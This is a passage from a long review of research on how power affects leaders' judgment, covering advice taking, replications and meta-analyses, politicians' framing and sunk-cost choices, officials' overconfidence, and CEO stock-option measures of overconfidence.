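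A low weight can be sensible if the adviser knows less than she does. But when two people are equally well informed and neither knows whose estimate is closer, averaging the two is a good rule, because their errors often lie on opposite sides of the truth and partly cancel. Averaging gives the advice a weight of 0.5, which would move the leader's estimate to 11%. Most people give advice much less weight than that, whether or not they have power.

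See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, ran four studies of whether power further reduces the weight people give to advice. In an online experiment, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. After making these estimates, they wrote about having power, lacking it, or their recent meals, so the writing could not have changed their first answers. They then rated their confidence and saw answers presented as another participant's, which were correct to the nearest dollar. Finally, they estimated the values again.

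| Group | Weight of advice | Confidence in first estimates, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| High power | 0.19 | 4.32 |
| Control | 0.26 | 3.96 |
| Low power | 0.28 | 3.90 |

This experiment is more useful than most of the perspective-taking evidence because it had a control group. The control group's results were close to the low-power group's, so the effect came from people who felt powerful rather than from timidity in those who felt powerless. The high-power and control groups differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. In the accident example, giving advice the weight the control group gave it would raise the leader's estimate from 2% to 6.7%, while the high-power group's weight would raise it to 5.4%. Feeling powerful reduces the effect of advice here, but people's ordinary reluctance to take advice reduces it much more.

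See and colleagues also tested two possible explanations for power's effect on the use of advice. Participants' confidence explained part of the effect, but their own ratings of how readily they took other people's perspectives explained none of it. The failure of the restaurant experiment is therefore only weak evidence against this one. Power may make people less willing to use what others tell them without making them worse at imagining what others think.

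To test whether ignoring advice made people less accurate, See and colleagues ran another experiment in which 126 students estimated the tuition fees of seven universities. The advice came from real earlier participants and varied in quality. The high-power and low-power groups were about equally accurate before seeing the advice. After seeing it, the high-power group was off by an average of $10,015 and the low-power group by $8,748. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twelve, so it is weak evidence of a difference. The evidence is stronger when each group is compared with how it would have done by always averaging its first estimates with the advice. High-power students did $1,542 worse than that, and low-power students $498 worse.

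Outside the laboratory, the effect was tiny. See and colleagues asked 208 people who were about to start a business degree, most of them still in full-time work, how much say they had over pay, hiring and other decisions. Colleagues then rated how open each person was to advice. The correlation between power and openness was -0.09, which could be due to chance. It became statistically significant, at -0.12, only after the researchers adjusted for gender, time spent working together and whether colleagues thought the person was a good leader. The last adjustment could have distorted the result, because colleagues probably judge someone a good leader partly by whether she listens.

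### Ignoring experts

Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012) reported in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* that people who feel powerful ignore advice even from those who plainly know better. This is more worrying than giving little weight to a stranger's guess about a jar of coins, which a leader might reasonably do.

In one experiment, 132 students estimated the money in jars and could earn a dollar for each close answer. Some learned that their adviser had practised and received feedback, and others had an adviser who had not practised. The low-power group gave advice an average weight of 0.63, compared with 0.14 for the high-power group. When the adviser had practised, high-power students ignored the advice in 75.5% of their judgments, compared with 9.4% for low-power students. In another experiment, with 199 students, some advisers had scored in the top 5% in an earlier session. Low-power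 students paid more attention to these advisers than to average ones, while high-power students treated the two alike.

Tost and colleagues think that an expert threatens a powerful person's standing, and that the powerful person responds by competing over who is right, which makes them more confident. Consistent with this, high-power students with an expert adviser reported the most competitive feelings on questionnaires. In a final experiment, powerful participants who had been led to feel cooperative toward their advisers gave more weight to experts' advice than to novices'.

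If these results are right, power does the most damage when the advice is best. But the effects are surprisingly large. In the jar experiment, the high-power and low-power groups differed in the weight they gave to advice by about 1.4 standard deviations, roughly three times the difference See and colleagues found after a very similar writing task. Paying participants for accuracy, or using students in a laboratory, might explain some of the gap.

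In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, the three behavioural scientists who write the blog Data Colada (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) reported evidence of fraud in four papers co-authored by Francesca Gino, the second author of the advice paper. They said they believed that many more of her papers contained fake data. Gino denies falsifying data, and the advice paper is not one of the four.

Many Co-Authors, a project that some of Gino's collaborators set up afterwards, asked her 143 co-authors where the data for 138 joint papers came from and whether they were still available. The organisers publish the answers without vetting them and leave it to others to judge the papers. The advice paper's author note names the laboratories that hosted the studies, at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, but not who collected or handled the data. There is no documented finding that the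 paper's data are false, but no documented independent check has confirmed them either. Until the data are independently checked and found sound, the work of See and colleagues is the safer guide, and it points to a modest effect.

### Strangers and subordinates

In all the laboratory experiments on advice, the adviser was a stranger who gave only a number. An engineer who warns the dam's director can explain the warning, and a good explanation might sway her more than a number alone. But the engineer may also depend on her for his job. See and colleagues excluded supervisors and direct reports from their workplace ratings, so those ratings don't show how people with power treat warnings from subordinates either.

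An adviser's dependence on the leader can also change the advice before the leader hears it. Suppose the adviser believes the risk is 20% but thinks it wiser to say 10%. A leader who starts at 2% and gives the advice a weight of 0.3 ends at 4.4%, and the project goes ahead, even though she would have given a franker adviser the same weight.

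## Meta-analyses and replications of power research

In a meta-analysis, researchers collect every study of a question that they can find, convert the results to a common scale and average them, usually giving larger studies more weight. In a replication, they run one study again, usually with more people. Researchers who pooled studies of power have mostly found what the theories predict, while those who repeated single experiments have mostly found small effects or none.

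### The largest meta-analysis

*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), by Sabey and colleagues, is the largest meta-analysis of power. It combines 1,712 effect sizes from 813 samples, with 269,534 participants in total, to test approach-inhibition theory's predictions about attention, thinking, emotion and behaviour.

The team found good support for the theory, with stronger results for rewards, good moods and bold behaviour than for threats, bad moods and holding back. Attention, thinking and emotion linked power to behaviour, and emotion accounted for most of the link. According to the W. P. Carey School of Business, people with power felt more pride, happiness and gratitude, and less fear, nervousness and distress.

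If emotion matters most, a leader's judgment could shift while the facts stay the same. In the week after a triumphant opening ceremony, the dam's director might approve a plan that she would have questioned a month earlier, even with the same flood tables. More data would not help much, but requiring her to wait two weeks before signing might.

A link between power and good moods does not show that power came first, because cheerful people may rate their own influence highly and other people may be more willing to promote them. In Fast and colleagues' third experiment on overconfidence, mood did not account for the effect of power. *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power* (2019) describes a later attempt to use online workers to build on a study by Fast and colleagues. Writing about a time when they had power did not improve the workers' emotions as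 expected, possibly in part because many of them dislike the writing task.

### Holding power and feeling powerful

Wei and Jiao (2025) give separate correlations for felt power and held power, adjusted for measurement error, in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, the published version of their meta-analysis. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

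| | Bold behaviour | Restrained behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling powerful | +0.23 (154 effects) | −0.16 (63 effects) |
| Holding power | +0.09 (39 effects) | +0.09 (5 effects) |

People who hold power tend to feel powerful (the correlation is 0.42), and almost all of the link between holding power and bold behaviour comes from this feeling. If two managers feel equally powerful, the more senior one is on average no bolder. Wei and Jiao's correlations imply that, among people who feel equally powerful, holding more power raises restraint by about 0.17, while the feeling that comes with power lowers it by about 0.09.

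If Wei and Jiao are right, a senior job makes people more restrained unless it also makes them feel powerful. Two directors with the same authority could act very differently. A board might also make a director more careful by changing how her staff treat her, without taking decisions away from her.

But the evidence for the restraining effect is thin. Wei and Jiao warn that it comes from only five papers. Their category of restrained behaviour includes helping, donating and trusting as well as silence and withdrawal, so a more restrained leader isn't necessarily more careful about danger. Their bold category includes taking advice and considering other people's perspectives as well as risk-taking and corruption, so a director who listened to her engineer would count as bold. Selection may also play a part, because someone who has risen high but feels no more powerful than a junior manager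 may always have been modest or anxious.

The correlation between felt power and bold behaviour also varies widely between settings. Wei and Jiao estimate that 80% of the true correlations lie between −0.15 and 0.55, so in some settings people who feel powerful are less bold. Culture explains some of this variation, as the correlation was higher in countries where people more readily accept unequal power. China scores 80 on the index of this acceptance and the United States scores 40, and Wei and Jiao's estimate implies a correlation about 0.16 higher in China.

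### Helping others

Concern for the people who would be harmed is harder to test, and the nearest evidence is about helping. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 effects from experiments with 14,871 people and found that making people feel powerful had no overall effect on how much they helped, gave or cooperated. The average effect was −0.03 standard deviations in published studies and −0.16 in unpublished ones, and neither was statistically significant.

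The effect of feeling powerful on helpfulness seemed to depend heavily on whether other people could see the behaviour. When they could, participants who felt powerful were 0.75 standard deviations more helpful than those who felt powerless. When nobody could see, the powerful participants were 0.37 standard deviations less helpful, though chance could explain that gap. A director who feels powerful might therefore pay for a village school in front of cameras but put off an inspection that nobody would notice.

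The paper's list of studies casts doubt on both figures. At least 18 of the 106 effects have a minus sign but a confidence interval entirely above zero, so either the sign or the interval must be wrong. If the minus signs are wrong, correcting them would raise the overall average by about 0.2 and bring the average for unseen behaviour close to zero. Four of the ten effects for visible behaviour seem to come from only two experiments, each listed once as unpublished work and once as a published paper, with the same number of participants and share of women. These problems probably don't change the finding of no large overall effect, but the contrast between seen and unseen behaviour needs checking.

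### What a missing control group hides

Zhu and colleagues list a high-power group and a low-power group for each experiment. Schaerer and colleagues found that most studies of power compare only these two groups. Another 74 studies compared a single power group with a control, 71 of them looking at high power and only three at low power.

Suppose researchers ask three groups how likely a project is to succeed. These invented averages show four possible results:

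| What is really happening | Powerful | Control | Powerless | Gap between powerful and powerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power raises optimism | 62% | 54% | 54% | 8 points |
| Powerlessness lowers optimism | 62% | 62% | 54% | 8 points |
| Both happen | 62% | 58% | 54% | 8 points |
| Power and powerlessness both raise optimism | 62% | 54% | 62% | 0 points |

Without the control group, the first three rows look identical. If the standard deviation is 20 points, researchers would report an effect of d = 0.4 in each case and might conclude that power makes people optimistic, even though someone promoted from an ordinary position to a powerful one would become 8 points more optimistic in the first row, no more optimistic in the second, and 4 points more optimistic in the third.

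In the last row, researchers would find no gap and wrongly conclude that power doesn't matter. This can happen in practice. In Schaerer and colleagues' experiments, powerless people took less action than powerful people, but the two groups were equally likely to treat other people as objects. Schaerer and colleagues argue that any unequal relationship encourages people to think about what they can get out of each other.

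Researchers can't correct older studies that lacked a control group by halving the gap between powerful and powerless people, because the control group's position relative to the two groups varies across experiments. In See and colleagues' experiment on advice, the powerful group accounted for nearly all of the gap. In the first investment decision in Sekścińska and colleagues' study, the powerful and powerless groups were about equally far from the control group. Averaging hundreds of these gaps gives a precise estimate of the overall gap, but doesn't show how much of it comes from having power and how much from lacking it.

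### Repeating single studies

The most relevant replication for risk is Khademi and colleagues' large experiment, in which power barely affected choices with money at stake. Research on power posing has also produced weak replications. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported, from an experiment with 42 people, that holding an expansive posture made people feel more powerful and take more risks. Ranehill, Dreber and colleagues (2015) tested 200 people in *Assessing the Robustness of Power Posing* and found no effect on risk tolerance. *Power Posing*, an entry in FORRT's list of replications, records two failures and one mixed result. In one of the failures, expansive postures made people feel less powerful.

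Lammers, Janka Stoker and Diederik Stapel reported in 2009 that two kinds of power, influence over others and freedom from others' influence, had opposite effects on stereotyping but similar effects on bold behaviour. Stapel admitted in 2011 to fabricating research data, which gave outsiders another reason to repeat the experiment. In *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"*, Mayiwar and Lai (2019) repeated it with 295 participants, compared with the original 113, and could not reproduce the effects on bold behaviour. Participants who recalled having influence over others stereotyped less than those who recalled being free from others' influence, but neither group differed clearly from the control group.

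Researchers from the original team replied in *Social and Personal Power* that these results largely supported the 2009 paper. They blamed the weaker stereotyping result on an unreliable measure, and the missing effect on bold behaviour on a change in the instructions. Both explanations are reasonable. The researchers also counted the similar effects of the two kinds of power on bold behaviour as a success, but both effects were about zero, so they were bound to be similar.

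Burgmer and Englich (2012) found that people who had written about having power were much better at golf putting (d = 0.71). *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, by Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), reports two golf experiments and three with other tasks. Across 603 people, the effect was 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.22). In the first golf experiment, independent raters saw far more power in the power group's essays than in the control group's (5.4 against 1.3 on an eight-point scale). But the two groups gave similar ratings of how much in charge they had felt in the situation they described, averaging 3.5 and 3.3 out of 5.

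Other repeats concern how people treat others and how readily they act:

- In a replication that FORRT's *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns* dates to 2025, 136 powerful and 129 powerless participants did not differ significantly in the outcome tested, in a study of concern for others.
- A student project tried to repeat a study of how power affects people with mixed feelings, and the attempt failed, according to FORRT's *From Power to Inaction*.
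- Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell, in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, found no sign in three studies that feeling powerful changes how much people care about their reputation.

Researchers also dispute whether power makes people more patient about future rewards. Priyanka Joshi and Fast reported in 2013 that it does, and Zhang and Smith questioned the finding in the same journal in 2018. A more patient leader might take distant dangers more seriously, so this is one of the few claims that imply power could improve a leader's judgment of risk.

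People who repeat studies often choose surprising ones, and golf has little to do with the central claims about power, so these failures might exaggerate how unreliable the field is. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues reduced this selection bias by drawing papers at random from 54 journals, although they could repeat only the studies for which they had the resources and expertise. They tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018.

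For about half of the papers (49.3%), the repeat found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the repeats, or roughly from 0.52 to 0.20 in d. Small samples can't explain these results, because most of the repeats were large enough to be almost certain of detecting an effect of the original size.

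Wei and Jiao's correlation between felt power and bold behaviour is 0.19 before their adjustment for measurement error. If it is exaggerated as much as the typical claim that Tyner and colleagues tested, the true figure is about 0.08. That is probably too low, because Tyner and colleagues repeated only positive results, while Wei and Jiao also included dissertations, which depend less on striking findings. A value between the two seems likely, and even 0.19 would mean that felt power accounts for less than 4% of the variation in how boldly people act.

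### Why pooled results and repeats disagree

Journals prefer positive results, and this alone can make a large meta-analysis misleading. Suppose 1,000 teams each compare 30 powerful people with 30 controls, and the true effect of power is d = 0.1. In experiments this small, a result is statistically significant only if the observed effect is above about 0.52. About 53 teams will observe an effect that large by chance, and their average observed effect will be about 0.62.

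Suppose journals publish all 53, along with a tenth of the other results. A meta-analyst would find 148 studies with an average effect of about 0.27. The studies include almost 9,000 people, so the 95% interval around that average would run only from 0.23 to 0.31 and exclude the true value. More studies of the same kind would only make it narrower. A single replication with 2,000 people in each group would give an estimate close to 0.1.

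Wei and Jiao checked for this bias and concluded there was little of it. One of their tests estimates how many unpublished studies showing no effect it would take to cancel a finding. The link between felt power and bold behaviour would take 4,672, far above the usual minimum of 780 for that many effects. But the test only checks whether there is any effect, so a finding can pass even if the estimated effect is several times too large. The invented meta-analysis would pass easily, since cancelling it would take more than 8,000 such studies. The link between held power and restrained behaviour failed the test, with 15 studies against a minimum of 35.

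Cusack and colleagues' paper shows how much a few small studies can change an estimate. When they combined their 603 participants with the 82 in the original golf and darts experiments, the estimated effect of power on motor skill rose from 0.09 to 0.19. The interval no longer included zero, though its lower end was only 0.001. A reader who saw only the combined figure could reasonably say that the evidence supports an effect.

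Researchers can also present a failed replication as a success by finding a group or condition in which the effect appears. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) traces this pattern in research on whether reading words about old age makes people walk more slowly. Several researchers who could not reproduce the original result published their studies as evidence that the effect depends on circumstances. The literature looked supportive, even though its results were compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one. Something similar may have happened in power research, where Maner's and Jordan's teams found opposite effects of insecure power on risk-taking, yet both results can count as evidence that security matters.

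The two kinds of research partly measure different things, so publication bias and flexible interpretation are not the whole explanation for their different results. Surveys of people at work can show a real link between power and boldness, even if some of it exists because bold people get promoted. Most of the replications tested whether a few minutes of priming changes behaviour, and that effect could be close to zero even if the link is real.

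Priming also has problems. More than half of the 399 power experiments that Schaerer and colleagues reviewed used it, according to Khademi and colleagues. In their own experiment, participants were much more likely to guess the hypothesis after priming than after receiving real control over lottery tickets. In two of Imada and colleagues' three studies, priming did not change how powerful people felt. A modified version did in the third, but concern for reputation still did not change.

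Research on money has had the same problem. *Show Me the Money* reports experiments with 4,649 participants. Four of the five methods tested made people think about money, but none consistently affected anything else the researchers measured, contrary to what they had expected from the published literature.

These failed replications are strong evidence against priming effects, but much weaker evidence about people who control jobs and budgets every day. That control may affect how they act even if a writing task does not. Wei and Jiao's meta-analysis can't settle this because most of its evidence is about felt power.

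## Studies of politicians and other real office-holders

Politicians who vote on taxes and colonels who send soldiers into danger hold real power, so researchers don't need a writing exercise to make them feel powerful. Political scientists have given politicians, officers and civil servants the same problems as members of the public and compared their answers. A difference wouldn't prove that holding office changed anyone, because voters and promotion boards favour some kinds of people over others. Some researchers have got round this problem by comparing candidates who narrowly won elections with those who narrowly lost.

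### Legislators and citizens

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, tested serving members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel. In a 2018 Good Authority article, *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies*, Sheffer and Loewen write that the legislators answered questions on tablets and laptops during hour-long interviews. Several thousand citizens answered the same questions online.

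One of the problems came from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the standard version, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Some participants read the same programmes described by how many people would die. Under the first, 400 people die for certain. Under the second, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Both versions describe the same outcomes, so the wording shouldn't affect which programme people choose.

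Legislators and citizens were both much more likely to gamble when the problem was described in terms of losses. When it was described in terms of gains, 41% of legislators and 36% of citizens chose the gamble. When it was described in terms of losses, 80% of legislators and 71% of citizens did. *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives* (Sheffer and Loewen, 2018) found that the wording also changed the choices of 440 local politicians in the United States. In a similar test by the World Bank, 22% of respondents chose the risky policy when the outcomes were described as gains and 65% when they were described as losses. An engineer who wants the dam's director to take a risk could therefore influence her by describing the same numbers as losses.

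The *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* give the results for all four problems, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | Legislators | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the gamble in the disease problem | 63% (53–71) | 54% (51–57) |
| Voted to extend a loan programme that had lost money | 84% (80–87) | 71% (70–72) |
| Chose the economic plan described as current policy | 67% (63–72) | 64% (63–66) |
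| Lowest sum worth a two-year wait, instead of $10 million in six months | $14.3m (13.9–14.7) | $14.6m (14.4–14.8) |

The legislators were a little more willing to gamble. The gap is a d of about 0.2, similar in size to Wei and Jiao's correlation of 0.09 between holding power and bold behaviour. But only 154 legislators answered the disease problem, and chance could explain the gap. Legislators are also older and more often male than the average citizen, but comparing them with citizens of the same age and sex made no consistent difference.

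The evidence on the last two problems is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. Sheffer and colleagues write in the abstract that politicians stick more to existing policy, but the overall gap between politicians and citizens is only three points. Two-thirds of the legislators were Belgian, and they were no more likely than Belgian citizens to stick to existing policy. Legislators and citizens were also about equally patient.

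### Good money after bad

Legislators and citizens differed most clearly on the loan programme. Participants read that the government had lent $500 million to small businesses five years earlier and expected to get it all back. It had recovered only $450 million in one version and $300 million in another. The department in charge now wanted another $100 million, and predicted that this would recover both the shortfall and the new money. The 13-point gap between the two groups equals a d of about 0.4.

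Sheffer and colleagues see this as the sunk-cost fallacy, continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. But if the department's forecast is right, someone who ignored past spending could still vote for the extension, because the government would spend $100 million and get back either $150 million or $300 million.

If the legislators were chasing losses, they should also have been keener to continue after a larger loss. But 81% supported the extension after the larger loss and 86% after the smaller one, a difference that chance could explain. So they may instead have had more faith in the department's forecast, even though its previous one had been wrong. That would still be a concern for risk judgment. The dam's director would make a similar mistake if she accepted a contractor's assurances about a repair after his last one had failed.

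Political views don't explain the gap. Legislators who opposed government intervention in the economy were less likely to support the extension than those who favoured it, but 81% of them still did, compared with 71% of citizens.

Politicians may also have learned that voters dislike waste and want to see projects finished. In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that people rewarded decision makers who took sunk costs into account. If legislators had been trying to please voters, they should have supported the extension more when the vote was public. Some of them read that an election was a month away and that reporters were asking how they would vote. Support in that group was 81%, compared with 86% among the others, so there is no sign that publicity increased support. But legislators may always feel that voters are watching, even in an interview.

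In a small follow-up to the World Bank test, staff of DFID, then Britain's international development ministry, answered alone and then again after a short discussion in pairs. The discussion removed the sunk-cost bias but made no real difference to how they responded to outcomes worded as gains or losses.

Renshon (2015), in *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, tested whether people persist with failing plans because they fear humiliation. He recruited political and military leaders from an executive programme at Harvard, along with a comparison group of similar age and background. He made some participants, chosen at random, worry about their standing relative to others. Everyone then decided how much to keep investing in something that was going badly, in both a hypothetical investment task and the Island Game, a game about war and peace with real money at stake.

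Renshon found that fear of losing status made participants more likely to keep investing in a failing project. This fits Jordan's experiments, in which people with insecure power took more risk. But Renshon also found that power protected people against the worst effects of losing status, which conflicts with the idea that power generally makes judgment worse. If he is right, a director who expects public embarrassment over a leaking dam is less likely to keep spending money on it when her position gives her plenty of control. He could randomly assign the threat to status but not participants' careers, so the powerful participants may have been calmer people to begin with.

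### How far elites differ from the public

Joshua Kertzer (2022) collected experiments run on both political elites (such as politicians, civil servants and military officers) and ordinary people. He made 162 comparisons of how much a change, such as a different wording, affected each group. The effects differed significantly in 39 of them, or in 19 after a correction for the number of tests. Kertzer concluded that elites and the public respond to experiments in much the same way.

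Kertzer's result supports studying ordinary people to learn about politicians. But he compared how much the two groups changed their answers, rather than the answers themselves. Suppose a new wording raises support for a risky plan from 30% to 50% among citizens and from 60% to 80% among ministers. Support rises by 20 points in both groups, so he would find no difference, although the ministers are far more willing to take the risk.

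Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, compared the answers of elites and ordinary people in the experiments' control groups. The correlation was 0.87, so options that more citizens supported usually had more elite support too. This doesn't rule out a steady gap between the groups. If ministers were always 13 points more willing than citizens to take a risk, the correlation would still be perfect.

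Guntermann and Lenz also found that many of the experiments could reveal little about whether elites and the public respond differently. They removed 23 comparisons that were placebos or did not concern political decisions, and combined similar ones, which left 90. Only 28 of these showed a significant effect on the public, and only 30 on elites. When a wording changes nobody's mind, elites and the public appear to respond identically.

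Of the 30 that did affect elites, 19 (63%) had a significantly different effect on the public. That share is probably too high. Many of the elite samples were small, which probably exaggerates the significant effects found in them and therefore the gap with the public. The true share is probably between Kertzer's 12% and this 63%, a range too wide to settle whether results from ordinary people apply to leaders.

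In one of the exceptions, a study by Steven Rosenzweig, politicians misjudged the risk of supporting political violence. Ordinary people thought that voters would reject candidates who supported it, while politicians thought, if anything, that it might help. Politicians who make this mistake could encourage violence that harms other people and lose votes as a result.

### Overconfidence among national security officials

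Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries. They were studying at defence colleges in Canada, Norway and the United States and at NATO's own college. The survey was part of their course, and in most classes more than 90% of students took part, which makes the results more representative than those of surveys that busy officials can ignore.

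Officials estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time. When they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All 19 classes were overconfident, as were both soldiers and civilians. In Moore and Healy's terms, this is closest to overprecision.

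Friedman scored the officials by squaring the gap between each estimate and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. An official who says 90% therefore scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Only 57% of the statements that officials rated 90% likely were true, so those estimates scored about 0.35 on average. The average official scored 0.28 overall, and 68% of officials did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The statements they thought more likely were more often true, but their excessive certainty cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge.

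Holding office did not obviously make overconfidence worse. Friedman gave one class's survey to 775 people recruited online, and they were about as overconfident as the officials. But the officials had spent their careers on these subjects, so one might expect them to be better judges of what they knew. Perhaps expertise helped and authority harmed, and the two effects cancelled out. Friedman's comparison can't test this, because the two groups differed in both expertise and authority.

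The officials also tended to overestimate the chances that a statement they were asked about was true. Some were asked for the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to each such pair should add up to 100%. They added up to 110% on average, and to more than 100% for 244 of 280 questions. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false.

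In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman argues that analysts are less likely to make such errors if they estimate the chances of several explanations at once. Similarly, if a dam's board asks only how likely the spillway is to hold, it will probably get a more reassuring answer than if it also asks how likely the spillway is to fail.

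Friedman also tested a simple remedy. Some officials, chosen at random, spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and would have done better with less certainty. They averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better), but still did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so it is unknown how long the benefit lasts.

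These were quick answers to survey questions, and the officials would probably have taken more care over real decisions. Friedman cites three studies of intelligence agencies' working estimates, with mixed results. David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit were underconfident. Nicholas Miller found that American estimates about the spread of nuclear weapons were overconfident at first and later improved. A third study, of 99 American forecasts, found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. An agency's written judgment therefore doesn't always share the overconfidence of a person's first impression, and a leader who relies on her first impression loses this protection.

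### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Researchers can get around the selection effect by comparing candidates who barely won with candidates who barely lost. A candidate who wins 70% of the vote probably differs from one who wins 30% in fame, money, talent and confidence. When the split is 50.1% to 49.9%, something as minor as rain in one district could have reversed the result. Across many such elections, the narrow winners and losers should be alike on average, except that the winners hold office. If the two groups later behave differently, office is the likely cause.

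Suppose researchers measure candidates' overconfidence on a 100-point scale two years after an election, with the same number of candidates in each group:

| Result of the election | Average overconfidence |
|---|---|
| Lost easily | 44 |
| Lost narrowly | 50 |
| Won narrowly | 54 |
| Won easily | 60 |

The 4-point gap between narrow winners and narrow losers is a better estimate of the effect of office than the 10-point gap between all winners, who average 57, and all losers, who average 47. Most of the other 6 points exist because more confident candidates win more votes.

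Enemark and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians*, used this method in Zambia. They recruited politicians who had narrowly won or lost an earlier election to play games that measure reciprocity, the tendency to return what others give. In a typical game, one player sends money to another, the researchers increase the amount, and the second player decides how much to send back.

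Holding office made politicians more reciprocal. The result is direct evidence that office can change people's behaviour, since the study's design largely removes the selection effect, but the games did not measure overconfidence or risk judgment. It also fits poorly with Magee and Smith's theory, which implies that power makes people feel more distant from others, although politicians may return favours because their work depends on it, not because they feel close to anyone. Enemark and colleagues note that both bribery and ordinary bargaining between legislators rely on reciprocity. Reciprocity could also affect safety if a politician hesitates to act on a warning about a company that has helped her.

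The method depends on nobody being able to control the result of a close race. If candidates with friends among the vote counters win most close races, the winners will be better connected than the losers. Researchers also have to reach the losers, some of whom may have left politics. The findings apply to candidates in close races, who may respond to office differently from those who win easily.

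Narrowly losing an election may also change a person, so the losers are not a neutral control group. Researchers would need a third group, such as people who considered running but decided not to.

The same method can also show how much it matters who wins. *Electing amateur politicians reduces cross-party collaboration* (2025) uses 5,875 US House elections in which an amateur ran against a sitting member, and compares districts that narrowly elected the amateur with districts that narrowly kept the incumbent. Someone holds the seat in either case, so a difference reflects who the representative is and how much experience they have, not the effect of holding office. The districts that chose amateurs got less cooperation between the parties.

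Researchers can also measure the same people before and after they take office, which removes differences that were there all along. But a war or a recession after the election might make everyone more pessimistic, so researchers also need to follow similar people who did not take office. They have to start early, because candidates may become more confident during the campaign, and a first measurement on polling day would miss that change. Following narrow winners and narrow losers from before the campaign would deal with most of these problems.

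### How much power the participants had

Most of the people in these studies have far less power than a head of government. A member of the Israeli parliament has one vote among 120, and a Canadian member had one among 308 at the time of Sheffer's interviews. Most members vote with their party, so a legislator might feel little more in control than a middle manager. Friedman's officers were mostly colonels or officers of similar rank, who carry out decisions that others make.

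The studies of legislators and officials also mostly compare people inside government with people outside it, rather than people with different amounts of power. Comparing ministers with ordinary members of the same parliament would be more informative, especially if researchers had tested the ministers before their appointment. If power distorts judgment more as it grows, a small gap between legislators and citizens could exist alongside a much larger one between presidents and everyone else. But a president also has more advisers, and nobody can tell from an hour-long interview with a legislator whether she would listen to them.

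## Company records on powerful and overconfident chief executives

Chief executives rarely fill in psychologists' questionnaires, but large American companies have to disclose what their top executives earn and what shares and options they hold. Economists use these records to infer how well an executive expects her company to do, and they use job titles and board seats to measure how much power she has. The records cover real decisions over many years, but the executives' personalities and power were not randomly assigned, so it is hard to tell whether either one caused those decisions.

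### The option rule

A stock option is the right to buy a company's share at a fixed price, typically for ten years. If that price is $30 and the share rises to $54, the holder can buy at $30, sell at $54 and keep $24. Traders would call this option 80% "in the money".

An outside investor with many other investments could reasonably keep such an option, but a chief executive can't sell the option itself or bet against her own company's shares, and she could lose both her wealth and her job in a bad year. Even a slightly cautious executive should therefore cash in once the gain is large enough and put the money elsewhere. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2004) infer that executives who repeatedly fail to do so are overconfident about their ability to keep the share price rising.

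Their main rule applies to options in their fifth year. By then, an executive with ordinary caution and about two-thirds of her wealth in the company should have cashed in at least part of any option that is more than 67% in the money. They classify an executive as overconfident if she fails to do this on at least two occasions.

Suppose the company that owns the dam pays its director with options on 100,000 shares at $30. In the fifth year the price reaches $54, which is above the threshold of about $50. She could take $2.4 million and put it in an index fund, where at 8% a year it would grow to about $3.5 million by the tenth year. Or she could keep the options:

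| Share price in the tenth year | Options kept | Options cashed in and invested |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | $5.0 million | $3.5 million |
| $54 | $2.4 million | $3.5 million |
| $30 or less | nothing | $3.5 million |

Keeping the options pays off if the price ends above about $65, which takes growth of less than 4% a year, so it isn't a foolish bet on average. The rule still counts it as a sign of overconfidence because the director already depends on the company for her salary and reputation, and the bet could leave her with nothing when she most needs the money.

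Malmendier and Tate also used two other rules, and the number of overconfident executives depends heavily on the choice:

| What the executive did | Executives who counted as overconfident |
|---|---|
| At least twice, kept options that were more than 67% in the money in year five | 58 of 113 |
| Ever kept an option until its last year | 85 of 661 |
| Bought company shares in more years than she sold them, during her first five years in the data | 97 of 158 |

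The first two rules are only modestly correlated (0.25), and the share-buying rule is barely correlated with either (0.06 and 0.01). Malmendier and Tate think all three measure the same thing, but correlations this low suggest that each also measures a good deal else.

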